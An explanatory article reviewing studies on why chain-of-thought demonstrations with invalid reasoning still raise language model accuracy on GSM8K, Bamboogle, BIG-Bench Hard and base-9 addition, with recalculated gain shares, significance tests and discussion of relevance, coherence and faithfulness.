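# Why invalid chain-of-thought demonstrations still help language models

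## What is an invalid chain-of-thought demonstration?

Chain-of-thought prompting improves a language model's answers to questions that take several steps. The prompt gives a few worked examples, with the reasoning spelled out, before the real question, and the model then writes its own reasoning before it answers. An invalid demonstration is a worked example whose steps do not logically lead to its answer. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, and Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, found that most of the improvement remains when the reasoning in the examples is invalid.

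### Prompts with demonstrations

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the text contains several questions with answers and then a last question without one, the model will likely answer that question in the same form as the others. Each solved example is a demonstration, and researchers call the effect in-context learning. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as happening "without any gradient updates", which means that the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, do not change. The demonstrations therefore affect the model only through the prompt, so a researcher can easily test their effect by rewriting them, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the scores.

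In standard prompting, each demonstration contains only a question and its answer, and the model replies with only an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) add a chain of thought to each demonstration, which is a series of steps in ordinary language that leads from the question to the answer. In their example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After a standard demonstration, the model answers 27. After a demonstration with reasoning, it first writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, then gives the correct answer. The steps the model writes for a new question are the generated chain, which some papers call a trace.

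Writing out steps can help partly because the model reads back its own output, so a subtotal, once written, is available to every later step. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through the network allows only a fixed depth of computation, whereas written steps let the model record a partial result and build on it. The order of the reasoning and the answer therefore matters. When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its reasoning, it did about as well as with standard prompting.

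They wrote eight demonstrations by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests. One of these tests was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest GPT (OpenAI) and PaLM (Google) models. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with standard prompting.

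### One demonstration in three versions

In one of those eight demonstrations, which Wang and colleagues lightly edited and reused, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The question is how many they have left in total.

| Part of the demonstration | Standard | Valid chain of thought | Invalid chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the question | none | Leah had 32, her sister 42 | Leah had 32, her sister 42 |
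| First new step | none | In total they had 32 + 42 = 74 | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah |
| After eating 35 | none | 74 − 35 = 39 left | 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 left |
| Answer | 39 | 39 | 39 |

Every equation in the right-hand column is correct arithmetic, but the steps are not a valid way to answer the question. Leah's sister does have 10 more chocolates than Leah, but that difference doesn't help find how many remain. The next step adds the 35 eaten chocolates to the difference, and the sum, 45, corresponds to nothing in the story. The solution then subtracts 6, a number that appears in neither the question nor any earlier step. The result happens to be 39, the right answer.

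"Invalid" covers two faults here. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) distinguishes a step's validity, meaning its logical correctness, from its utility, which is roughly how much it helps reach the answer. By these definitions, 42 − 32 = 10 is valid but useless, while the subtraction of 6 does not follow from anything. Wang and colleagues concede that the first step could follow from the facts, but most of the steps they wrote neither help nor follow from what comes before.

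Wang and colleagues divide a chain into two components. Bridging objects are the things a chain must pass through to reach the answer. In arithmetic these are the numbers and equations, such as 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39 in the valid chain about Leah. Language templates are the words around them, such as "in total they had", which describe how the objects relate and guide the model towards the next one. The invalid version keeps the opening facts but changes both components after that. The numbers 10 and 45 replace 74, and a comparison between the sisters replaces the total. Wang and colleagues chose drastic changes because a minimal edit, such as one wrong digit, would have left most of a good solution for the model to follow.

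The same division works for factual questions, where the bridging objects are people, places and other entities. The test was Bamboogle, a set of 125 human-written questions that each require joining two facts from Wikipedia and that, according to *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023), a Google search cannot answer directly. One demonstration asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah. The valid chain goes from Dambar Shah to his child Krishna Shah, and then to Krishna's child Rudra. The invalid chain ends with the same correct name, but its steps don't support the answer. It goes from Dambar Shah to the Gorkha Kingdom, then to the kingdom's founder, Dravya Shah, and then to a child of Dravya's who is supposedly also called Rudra Shah.

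Researchers usually take an invalid demonstration to be one that still ends on the correct answer. All the demonstrations in Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts do. They tested on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which no model reported at the time had beaten the average human rater. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that eight of these tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing already scores fairly well on them. Some of Wang and colleagues' invalid demonstrations end on wrong answers. One of the eight arithmetic demonstrations leaves a man with 37 golf balls when he should have 33, and two of the four factual ones are also wrong. If anything, this makes their test harsher than the usual definition suggests.

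### Why failure seemed likely

Wang and colleagues describe the natural expectation that a prompt full of bad reasoning teaches the model to reason badly, which could be worse than showing it no reasoning at all. In the chocolate example, for instance, whoever wrote the demonstration could pick 6 only by knowing beforehand that the answer was 39. A model that copied this procedure onto a new question, without already having the answer, would have no way to choose the number to subtract. It would write something that looked like a solution but reached an arbitrary answer.

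Min and colleagues had already found that language models perform almost as well when the demonstrations in a prompt have random labels as when they have correct ones, although a model trained on wrongly labelled data tends to learn the wrong thing. They tested six models, each with two methods of inference, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as detecting hate speech or judging whether one sentence paraphrases another. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by between 0 and 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

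A random label is sometimes right (half the time if there are only two to choose from), so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. These results varied more than those for random labels. In three of the cases they report, the models kept 92% or more of the improvement that demonstrations bring. In a fourth, the classification score of a model called GPT-J fell by nearly 10 points, though the model still did better than with no demonstrations. Other features of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences, for instance, lowered the scores of most models in that test by 3 to 16 points. Wang and colleagues also cite later work by Yoo and colleagues, which found that the importance of correct labels varied with the task and the experimental set-up.

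Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, altered the reasoning in chain-of-thought demonstrations. On GSM8K, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters solved 10.11% of problems with standard prompting and 27.37% with chain-of-thought prompting. When Greek letters replaced the numbers in the demonstrations, the model still solved 25.70%, keeping about nine-tenths of the gain. With false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, it solved 24.39%. But on a task that required judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, demonstrations that assigned activities to the wrong sport lowered accuracy from 93.67% to 46.02%, far below the 71.08% the model reached with no reasoning in the prompt.

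The GSM8K figures are weaker evidence about invalid reasoning than they seem because, as Wang and colleagues object, most of the altered demonstrations were still correct. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had changed the questions to match the reasoning. If a boy starts with α toys in the reasoning, he also starts with α toys in the question, so adding the λ toys he receives is correct algebra. The false equations are real errors, but the model can still copy the plan of the solution, which is to work out the number of new toys and add them to the old ones. By contrast, the plan in the invalid version of the chocolate problem makes no sense.

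### Validity and faithfulness

Showing that illogical examples help a model does not establish that the model's own reasoning is illogical, or that its stated reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer. Each of those claims needs separate evidence.

A careful reader can check whether a demonstration is valid from the prompt alone, before the model generates anything. The chain the model then writes for the new question has to be checked separately, because good demonstrations do not guarantee good chains. Wei and colleagues, whose demonstrations were meant to be sound, inspected 50 chains in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer on GSM8K. The reasoning was correct in 48, and in the other two the model had reached the answer by coincidence. Such cases can be more common on harder problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* cites a benchmark on which invalid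 chains with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is valid.

The faithfulness of a generated chain depends on how the text relates to the computation behind the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell just by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because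 any explanation simplifies and some mismatch will always turn up.

A model can give a valid account of its reasoning that is unfaithful to how it reached the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Asked how it had got there, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This method is valid, but when the researchers traced the model's internal activity, they found that it had combined the results of two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5.

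The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it is not strictly a chain of thought. A model that writes out the carrying before it answers may well be using what it writes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a chain that does appear faithful. Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, and the researchers found internal features that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. Such direct evidence is hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Other researchers mostly use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that what these tests show about faithfulness can vary by task or model.

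## How much of the gain survives when the demonstrations are invalid?

About three-quarters of the gain survived in the main experiment by Wang and colleagues. They tested text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions, on the same questions with valid demonstrations, with their hand-written invalid ones, and with standard prompting. The questions were a random 800 of the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set and all 125 in Bamboogle.

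On GSM8K, the model got 15.4% right with standard prompting, 48.5% with valid demonstrations and 39.5% with invalid ones. Wang and colleagues scored Bamboogle by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit to an answer that shares some words with the correct one. The model scored 20.6 with standard prompting, 45.2 with valid demonstrations and 39.4 with invalid ones. On both tasks, invalid demonstrations did worse than valid ones but much better than standard prompting.

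Wang and colleagues chose these two tasks because chain-of-thought prompting helps a lot on them. They also tried the original GPT-3, without the extra training, but set it aside because chain-of-thought prompting barely improved its performance. These choices make sense, since they could only measure how much of a gain survives where there was a clear gain to begin with. But the choices leave open what happens on tasks where written-out reasoning helps only a little.

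### Share of the score and share of the gain

Wang and colleagues write that invalid demonstrations achieve "over 80-90% of the performance" of valid ones. For text-davinci-002's final answers, the figures are 81% on GSM8K (39.5 divided by 48.5) and 87% on Bamboogle. These percentages overstate how much of the gain survives, because they include questions the model answers correctly with no reasoning in the prompt. Standard prompting reaches 32% of the valid score on GSM8K and 46% on Bamboogle, though by definition it keeps none of the gain.

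The share of the gain that survives is the increase over the standard score with invalid demonstrations, divided by the increase with valid ones. On GSM8K, valid demonstrations raised accuracy by 33.1 points and invalid ones by 24.1, so the invalid ones kept 73% of the gain. On Bamboogle, the increases were 24.6 and 18.8 points, so the invalid ones kept 76%. Wang and colleagues don't report these shares, so the last two columns below are calculations from their published scores for text-davinci-002 and the three other models they tested.

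| Model and task | Standard | Valid | Invalid | Invalid score as % of valid score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 81% | 73% |
| text-davinci-002, Bamboogle | 20.6 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 87% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 94% | 92% |
| text-davinci-003, Bamboogle | 25.1 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 95% | 91% |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 86% | 76% |
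| PaLM, Bamboogle | 31.0 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 84% | 63% |
| Flan-PaLM, GSM8K | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% | 101% |
| Flan-PaLM, Bamboogle | 36.5 | 56.9 | 52.8 | 93% | 80% |

The two ways of counting differ most for PaLM on Bamboogle. With invalid demonstrations, PaLM keeps 84% of its valid score but only 63% of the gain, because its standard score is already more than half of its valid score. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM whose later training included written-out solutions to both kinds of problem, did very slightly better on GSM8K with the invalid demonstrations than with the valid ones. Wang and colleagues see a general trend in which models lose less when they already know more about the task.

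The Bamboogle shares are rough because the set is small. For text-davinci-002, the gain from valid demonstrations is about 31 questions, and a different result on three of those would have moved the share by about ten percentage points.

### Counting the intermediate steps

The upper end of "80-90%" comes from a different measure. Scoring only the final answer gives no credit to a chain that goes wrong in its last line, so Wang and colleagues also measured recall of bridging objects, the necessary intermediate results that the question doesn't state. In the chocolate problem from the prompt, these would be 74 and 39. A model that wrote 32 + 42 = 74 and then miscalculated 74 − 35 would have a recall of 50%. Wang and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which penalises wrong objects as well as missing ones.

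For GSM8K they took the required numbers from the dataset's worked solutions. They matched individual numbers rather than whole equations because the model sometimes writes "5 plus 3 is 8" where the solution has an equation. For Bamboogle they listed the required people, places and other entities by hand. A model could reach the right number through wrong reasoning, so they read 20 randomly chosen chains for each type of prompt that included reasoning. In those chains, wherever the number or entity was correct, the wording around it was correct too.

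With invalid demonstrations, text-davinci-002's recall of intermediate results fell from 43.9% to 39.8% on GSM8K and from 45.2% to 44.4% on Bamboogle, or to 91% and 98% of its scores with valid demonstrations. These percentages aren't comparable with the 73% and 76% above, because standard prompting produces no intermediate steps and so provides no baseline to subtract. On GSM8K, the model produced about 9% fewer of the intermediate results and 19% fewer correct answers, which suggests that its steps were affected less than its answers. That is plausible if small losses add up along the chain, since a correct answer usually needs every step to be right.

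### Whether the loss could be chance

Wang and colleagues conclude that there is "a low chance for any systematic difference" between valid and invalid demonstrations, partly because the model sometimes answered correctly only with the invalid ones. On 196 of the GSM8K questions, the model was right with one set of demonstrations and wrong with the other, and the invalid set gave the right answer on 62 of them. On Bamboogle, the invalid set gave the right answer on 6 of 20 such questions.

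The same counts are strong evidence of a systematic difference on GSM8K. If validity made no difference, each set of demonstrations would win about 98 of the 196 disagreements, but the valid set won 134. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, squares the difference between the two counts and divides it by their total. The result is (134 − 62)² / 196, or about 26, and anything above 3.84 passes the usual 5% threshold. The probability of a split this uneven arising by chance is below one in a million. The observed loss is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.6 to 12.4.

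On Bamboogle, the valid demonstrations did better, 14 to 6. Twenty flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so the sample is too small to tell whether validity helped. Neither test is in the paper, but both use only its published counts.

Wang and colleagues make two further arguments. First, they found that accuracy fell by a similar amount on GSM8K problems whether they needed few steps or many. But we would expect a systematic effect to lower accuracy at every level of difficulty. Second, they compared 20 questions that the model got right only with valid demonstrations with 20 that it got right only with invalid ones, and found much the same mix of arithmetic slips, missing steps and misreadings of the question. This is some evidence that invalid demonstrations don't cause a new type of mistake, though the samples are small. The comparison doesn't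 measure how often the model makes the usual types of mistake, and on GSM8K it made them more often with invalid demonstrations.

The evidence of a loss is weaker for text-davinci-003. Its 3-point drop on GSM8K is 24 questions out of 800. If its answers with valid and invalid demonstrations disagreed as often as text-davinci-002's did, McNemar's test statistic would be about 3, just short of the threshold for statistical significance. A newer model may therefore lose little or nothing.

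Even a clear result on GSM8K shows only that these eight invalid demonstrations did worse than these eight valid ones. The two sets also differ in wording and length, and one of the invalid examples ends with a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues lightly edited the original valid demonstrations before the experiment, and the effect of those edits gives some idea of how much such details matter. The edits changed the GSM8K score by 0.4 points, so wording is unlikely to explain a 9-point loss. On Bamboogle, they changed the score by 2.1 points, which is over a third of the 5.8 points lost with the invalid demonstrations.

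### More tasks and harder ones

Unnamed critics had objected that the findings about altered demonstrations rested on too few tasks, and that those tasks were too easy. Schaeffer and colleagues responded in a workshop paper at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. The objection that the tasks were too easy is odd for GSM8K, since text-davinci-002 failed more than half the questions even with valid demonstrations. It was fair to say there were too few tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues largely addressed this by using the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from sorting words and working out dates to following directions and evaluating logical expressions.

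The creators of BIG-Bench Hard had published three demonstrations with reasoning for each task. Schaeffer and colleagues corrected the errors they noticed in these to make a valid set, then put nonsensical or invalid steps into the reasoning to make an invalid set. According to their conference poster, they wrote each invalid demonstration once and did not revise it to improve the results. They think invalid demonstrations would probably have scored higher with some tuning.

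One of their invalid demonstrations evaluates "not ( ( not not True ) )". In logic, each "not" reverses the truth value. Working from the inside, "not True" is false, so "not not True" is true, and the remaining "not" makes the whole expression false. The invalid version reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. Removing this "not" reverses the value of the expression, but the demonstration then removes another "by the same logic", which reverses the value back. This leaves "not True", which is false, the correct answer.

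The two errors cancel because the expression has three negatives. Reducing any string of negatives to one gives the right answer only when the number of negatives is odd, so a model that learned this rule would fail on "not not True" itself. A demonstration about dates also reaches the right answer despite its errors. One step is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018, which is wrong by almost a year. The next step gives the date one year before today as 11/11/2018, which is correct for the original question but doesn't follow from the previous step.

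Schaeffer and colleagues tested only Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code. They could afford to test one model, and of the two suitable ones open to the public, Codex had gained more from chain-of-thought prompting in earlier results. Most of that gain came from algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. Codex had gained little or done worse on tasks that depended more on ordinary language. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the expected answer exactly, and they did not measure the intermediate steps.

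Averaged over all the tasks, valid demonstrations did best, invalid ones were "close behind", and standard prompting came last. The paper's text gives no figures for these averages, so readers can't calculate from it what share of the gain survived. "Close behind" might mean that the model kept nearly all of a large gain or perhaps half of a small one. The paper's title uses the phrase "equivalent gains", and on its web page Schaeffer and colleagues write that invalid prompts "can be as effective" as valid ones. Both descriptions are stronger than the result they report in the paper itself.

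The results also varied greatly from task to task, and no type of prompt was better than another on all of them. Invalid reasoning has no gain to lose on tasks where valid reasoning doesn't help, so including those tasks in the average makes the two look closer than they are on tasks where reasoning matters. With about 200 to 250 questions per task, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so some of the variation is probably noise.

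### Errors in the published demonstrations

While preparing their prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published demonstrations for at least three of the 23 tasks already contained errors. The creators of BIG-Bench Hard confirmed all three and accepted the corrections.

In a demonstration for a task called Multistep Arithmetic, the product −41 × −3 turns into −61 × −3. The answer given is 123, which is correct for the original numbers, while −61 × −3 would be 183. In a task about following directions, a walker who takes seven steps to the right ends up at position (0, 7) when the correct position is (0, 0). The third error is in Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth. As Schaeffer and colleagues print it, the faulty sentence differs from the corrected one only in misspelling a character's name once, as "Vine" instead of "Vina", so the logic is the same in both versions.

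Schaeffer and colleagues take the errors as a hint that demonstrations don't need to be logically correct. Their results weakly support this. With the corrected demonstrations, Codex's accuracy closely matched the published figures on every task except word sorting, so correcting the three prompts seems to have changed little. But the errors were small, such as a wrong digit or coordinate in an otherwise sound solution, and Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided errors of that kind.

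### How invalid the demonstrations were

The invalid prompts contain some correct reasoning, so they don't quite fit Wang and colleagues' description of the steps as "completely invalid" or Schaeffer and colleagues' phrase "completely illogical reasoning". The eight invalid arithmetic demonstrations contain 19 equations, all of them correct. In one demonstration, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. The solution follows an absurd plan. It adds 20 and 12 to get 32, asserts without basis that Jason has four times as many as Denny, and divides 32 by 4 to get 8, which is the right answer. The demonstration about "not not True" begins with accurate rules about brackets and the order of operations, and its last step is valid.

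The experiments tested what happens when a demonstration's overall argument fails but much else in it, usually including the answer, is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues leave for later work how far performance would fall with worse demonstrations. They suggest varying both how wrong the reasoning is and how many of the demonstrations are wrong. Wang and colleagues would also like to sort invalid reasoning by type, using the standard categories of informal fallacy. Each paper used one hand-written set of invalid demonstrations per task and gave no error bars, so it is hard to know how much the results depended on the particular examples.

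*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) later tested some of the same examples on stronger models. ChatGPT solved 77.3% of 600 GSM8K problems with valid demonstrations and 79.2% with Wang and colleagues' invalid ones. GPT-4 solved 89.8% with valid demonstrations and 89.5% with invalid ones. The paper also tested PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic questions, using invalid demonstrations whose reasoning supported the wrong answer. These lowered ChatGPT's accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.3%. The comparison did not include standard prompting, so it is unclear whether these models kept almost all of a large gain or gained little from valid demonstrations in the first place.

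For more recent models, the second explanation looks likely, at least in mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, told models to reason step by step on GSM8K and a harder problem set, MATH, and compared their accuracy with and without demonstrations. For strong models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models, eight demonstrations usually made no difference or lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing half of the text in the demonstrations with "XXX" did little harm in most cases. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still improved considerably with demonstrations.

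Cheng and colleagues also found a flaw in common scoring software that had made demonstrations look more useful than they were. The software took the last number in a model's output as its answer, while the instructions told the model to put its answer in a box. Models without demonstrations often followed the instructions and lost marks for correct answers, while those with demonstrations tended to copy a format the software could read. Fixing the scoring removed most of the advantage of demonstrations for strong models.

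## If valid logic is not what helps, what do the demonstrations supply?

Wang and colleagues think the demonstrations mainly supply a pattern of relevant and coherent reasoning to follow. They call a solution relevant if it uses the objects and topic of its own question, and coherent if no step depends on a later one. Their invalid demonstrations still had both properties. The bad solution to the chocolate problem starts from Leah's 32 chocolates and her sister's 42, stays on the topic of chocolates, and builds each step on earlier numbers. They then tested demonstrations that lacked these properties.

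### Breaking relevance and order

Wang and colleagues ran six experiments, breaking either relevance or coherence in the bridging objects, the language templates or both. They started each one from the valid demonstrations to keep the effects separate from those of the invalid logic they had already tested. To break relevance, they substituted random numbers and redid the arithmetic, or used the wording of a solution to another problem. They broke coherence by shuffling the numbers or the phrases.

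When neither the numbers nor the words are relevant, the demonstration answers the question about Leah's chocolates with a solution about Patricia's hair. Patricia wants to donate 19 inches and have 31 left, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, so she must grow another 50 − 29 = 21. When both components are out of order, the solution begins with the sisters eating "32 + 42 = 74" chocolates and having 32 left, before giving how many they had originally.

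These are the scores for text-davinci-002. The share of the gain is a calculation from the published GSM8K scores.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy | Share of GSM8K gain kept | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 48.5 | 100% | 45.2 |
| Invalid logic | 39.5 | 73% | 39.4 |
| Bridging objects out of order | 35.8 | 62% | 37.4 |
| Irrelevant language templates | 32.8 | 53% | 29.4 |
| Irrelevant bridging objects | 27.5 | 37% | 34.0 |
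| Language templates out of order | 25.8 | 31% | 32.1 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 23% | 33.8 |
| No reasoning (standard prompting) | 15.4 | 0% | 20.6 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | −13% | 23.9 |

The solution about Patricia's hair is valid reasoning, but it answers a different question from the one it is paired with. On GSM8K, demonstrations like this did worse than demonstrations with no reasoning, while invalid reasoning about the right question kept most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

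The model's own chains suggest why. Wang and colleagues read 20 chains generated after the fully irrelevant demonstrations, and 15 were off topic. Many were about the same few subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which are probably common in the model's mathematical training text. After demonstrations with shuffled wording, 14 of 20 chains were also out of order. So the model copied irrelevance and disorder but mostly did not copy invalid logic, possibly because the invalid solutions have no common rule to copy. For instance, one subtracts an unexplained 6, and another uses a made-up ratio between two people's lollipops.

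These experiments don't separate the causes cleanly. Replacing the numbers also changes the final answer, so the chocolate demonstration now ends on 21 instead of the correct 39, and some of the loss may come from that. Shuffling damages the logic as well as the order, and it makes the solution contradict the question, whereas the opening facts in the hand-written invalid solutions were correct. The ranking also depends on the model. On Bamboogle, PaLM scored 47.7 with irrelevant names and 25.7 with the right names shuffled, while text-davinci-002 did slightly better with the shuffled names.

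### Ability from training, format from the prompt

Wang and colleagues conclude that these models had already learned to solve such problems in training and learned little about reasoning from the prompt. On this view, the demonstrations mostly show the model that it should write a series of steps, in order, about the question.

The best evidence comes from Flan-PaLM, which was trained on problems like those in GSM8K and so should need very little from the prompt. It scored 21.8% on GSM8K with standard prompting and between 63.8% and 65.8% with every set of demonstrations that contained reasoning. Even the fully irrelevant set gave 64.5%. The content of the reasoning seems not to have mattered for this model, as long as the demonstrations included some. By contrast, text-davinci-003 scored only 16.2% with the irrelevant set, about the same as the 15.2% it scored with standard prompting.

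Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, found further support when they gave models GSM8K problems after demonstrations from other tasks, such as judging sentences about sport. The models still did arithmetic, and with some of these prompts they were nearly as accurate as with arithmetic demonstrations. A sports question followed by reasoning about sport is still relevant in the sense used here. The irrelevant demonstrations seem to have failed because they showed the model that an answer needn't address its own question.

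Relying on earlier training has a drawback. If we treat imitating the invalid reasoning in the demonstrations as the task, the model failed. Wang and colleagues worry that models may also ignore unusual information that they need from a prompt. They claim only that success on these benchmarks doesn't show that models learn to reason from demonstrations, not that models can't.

Schaeffer and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that "covariates", meaning other features that accompany valid logic in a normal demonstration, may be responsible for the gains. They don't say which features, and they couldn't have identified them from their experiment, because it compared only valid reasoning, invalid reasoning and no reasoning. Candidates include the format and the true information left in the invalid prompts, such as the rule that "not" comes before "and".

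The training explanation is that demonstrations can be invalid because the model already knows the method. Unlike the weaker conclusion, it predicts that errors will do more harm on tasks where the model has to learn the method from the prompt.

### Errors in an unfamiliar method

Addition in base 9 is a good test. It uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 86 and 57, we first add 6 + 7 = 13, which is one nine and 4 left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, which is one nine and 5 left over, so the answer is 154. The steps are easy, but a model has probably seen far more addition in base 10 than in base 9.

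Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, gave GPT-3.5 three demonstrations of such sums. They inserted what they call inaccurate thoughts among the eight correct steps of each solution and left the questions and answers unchanged. In the sum above, "13 + 8 = 21" appears right after 6 + 7 = 13. It is true in ordinary arithmetic but doesn't belong in the calculation, and the next step doesn't use it.

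| Demonstrations of base-9 addition | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| 8 correct steps each | 46.4% |
| 2 inaccurate steps added | 23.2% |
| 4 inaccurate steps added | 10.1% |
| 6 inaccurate steps added | 6.0% |

Two inaccurate steps removed more than half the gain, and six removed all of it. In the baseline, the model saw no demonstrations and was told to think step by step, which differs from standard prompting. But the baseline shows that GPT-3.5 could rarely do these sums without demonstrations, so the result fits the prediction. Gemini-Pro's score fell even more. It was 88.0% with clean demonstrations and dropped by 66.8 points with four inaccurate steps.

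Longer or messier demonstrations don't fully explain the loss. When Zhou and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts instead, such as the names of the five oceans, GPT-3.5 still scored 26.6% with six of them. They also paired each question with the solution to another question in the prompt. Accuracy was then 34.5%, which kept about 70% of the gain. These mismatched solutions still showed how to add in base 9, so the model seems to have been taking the method from the demonstrations.

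Two of their other tasks fit the prediction less well. One asked for translations of English commands into codes for movements, such as turning right four times. GPT-3.5 scored 8.8% without demonstrations and 32.7% with clean ones. With inaccurate steps it still scored between 22.7% and 29.1%, keeping more than half the gain on a task it could hardly do alone. On the other task, which was about family relationships, it scored 40.0% without demonstrations and 45.7% with clean ones. With inaccurate steps it scored between 28.3% and 36.7%, which is worse than with no demonstrations, even though it could already answer many of the questions. How well a model tolerates inaccurate steps therefore can't depend only on how much it already knows.

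The type of error probably matters too. These demonstrations contain a full correct solution, so in one way they are better than Wang and colleagues' invalid ones. But a stray addition that repeatedly appears in similar places looks like part of the method, and a model that hasn't already learned the method can't easily separate the two.

### From five demonstrations to forty

Schaeffer and colleagues had asked whether more invalid demonstrations would do more harm, and in base 9 they did. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 24.8% with one clean demonstration to 50.5% with five. When each demonstration contained six inaccurate steps, accuracy fell from 11.3% with one to 5.7% with five. One of these flawed demonstrations was slightly better than none, and five were slightly worse.

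Yang and colleagues used up to 40 demonstrations. They had GPT-4 write the extra ones, then corrupted the reasoning but kept the correct answers. In GSM8K solutions, they swapped plus with minus and times with divide. In questions about dates, they moved the dates in the reasoning by 30 days. In Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after each person flips it or leaves it alone, they changed "flipped" to "not flipped".

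With four or five demonstrations, the corrupted reasoning made little difference, as in the earlier studies. With 40, it cut accuracy roughly in half on GSM8K and the date questions. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model relies on what it learned in training when the prompt contains little evidence, and relies more on the prompt as examples are added. The original experiments used between three and eight demonstrations, which may have been too few for the prompt to outweigh training.

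Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on Coin Flip stayed fairly stable no matter how many demonstrations contained false reasoning. When they kept the reasoning but reversed the answers, accuracy fell sharply because the model began to reverse its own answers. Since the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", the model could apparently learn the link between question and answer while relying little on the steps between them.

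Swapping every plus with a minus is also a consistent rule, which a model could pick up from 40 examples. We don't know whether 40 solutions, each wrong in a different way, would be as damaging.

### Newer models without demonstrations

If the training explanation is right and demonstrations mostly prompt the model to write out ordered steps, they should not help the many newer models that do this anyway. Cheng and colleagues found roughly this for strong models on school mathematics, after fixing the scoring. For Qwen2.5-72B, even half-masked demonstrations could work as well as intact ones, or very slightly better.

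All their prompts, with or without demonstrations, included the instruction "Please reason step by step". That instruction already supplied what Wang and colleagues say demonstrations supply, so the comparison can't show whether demonstrations would help a model that otherwise had only the question.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with a simple instruction to reason in steps. Llama-3.1-8B solved 67.3% of GSM8K problems when given only the question, about 80% with demonstrations, and 81.4% with no demonstrations but the words "Let's think step by step". The instruction helped at least as much as the worked solutions, which is what we'd expect if the solutions helped mainly by prompting the model to write out steps.

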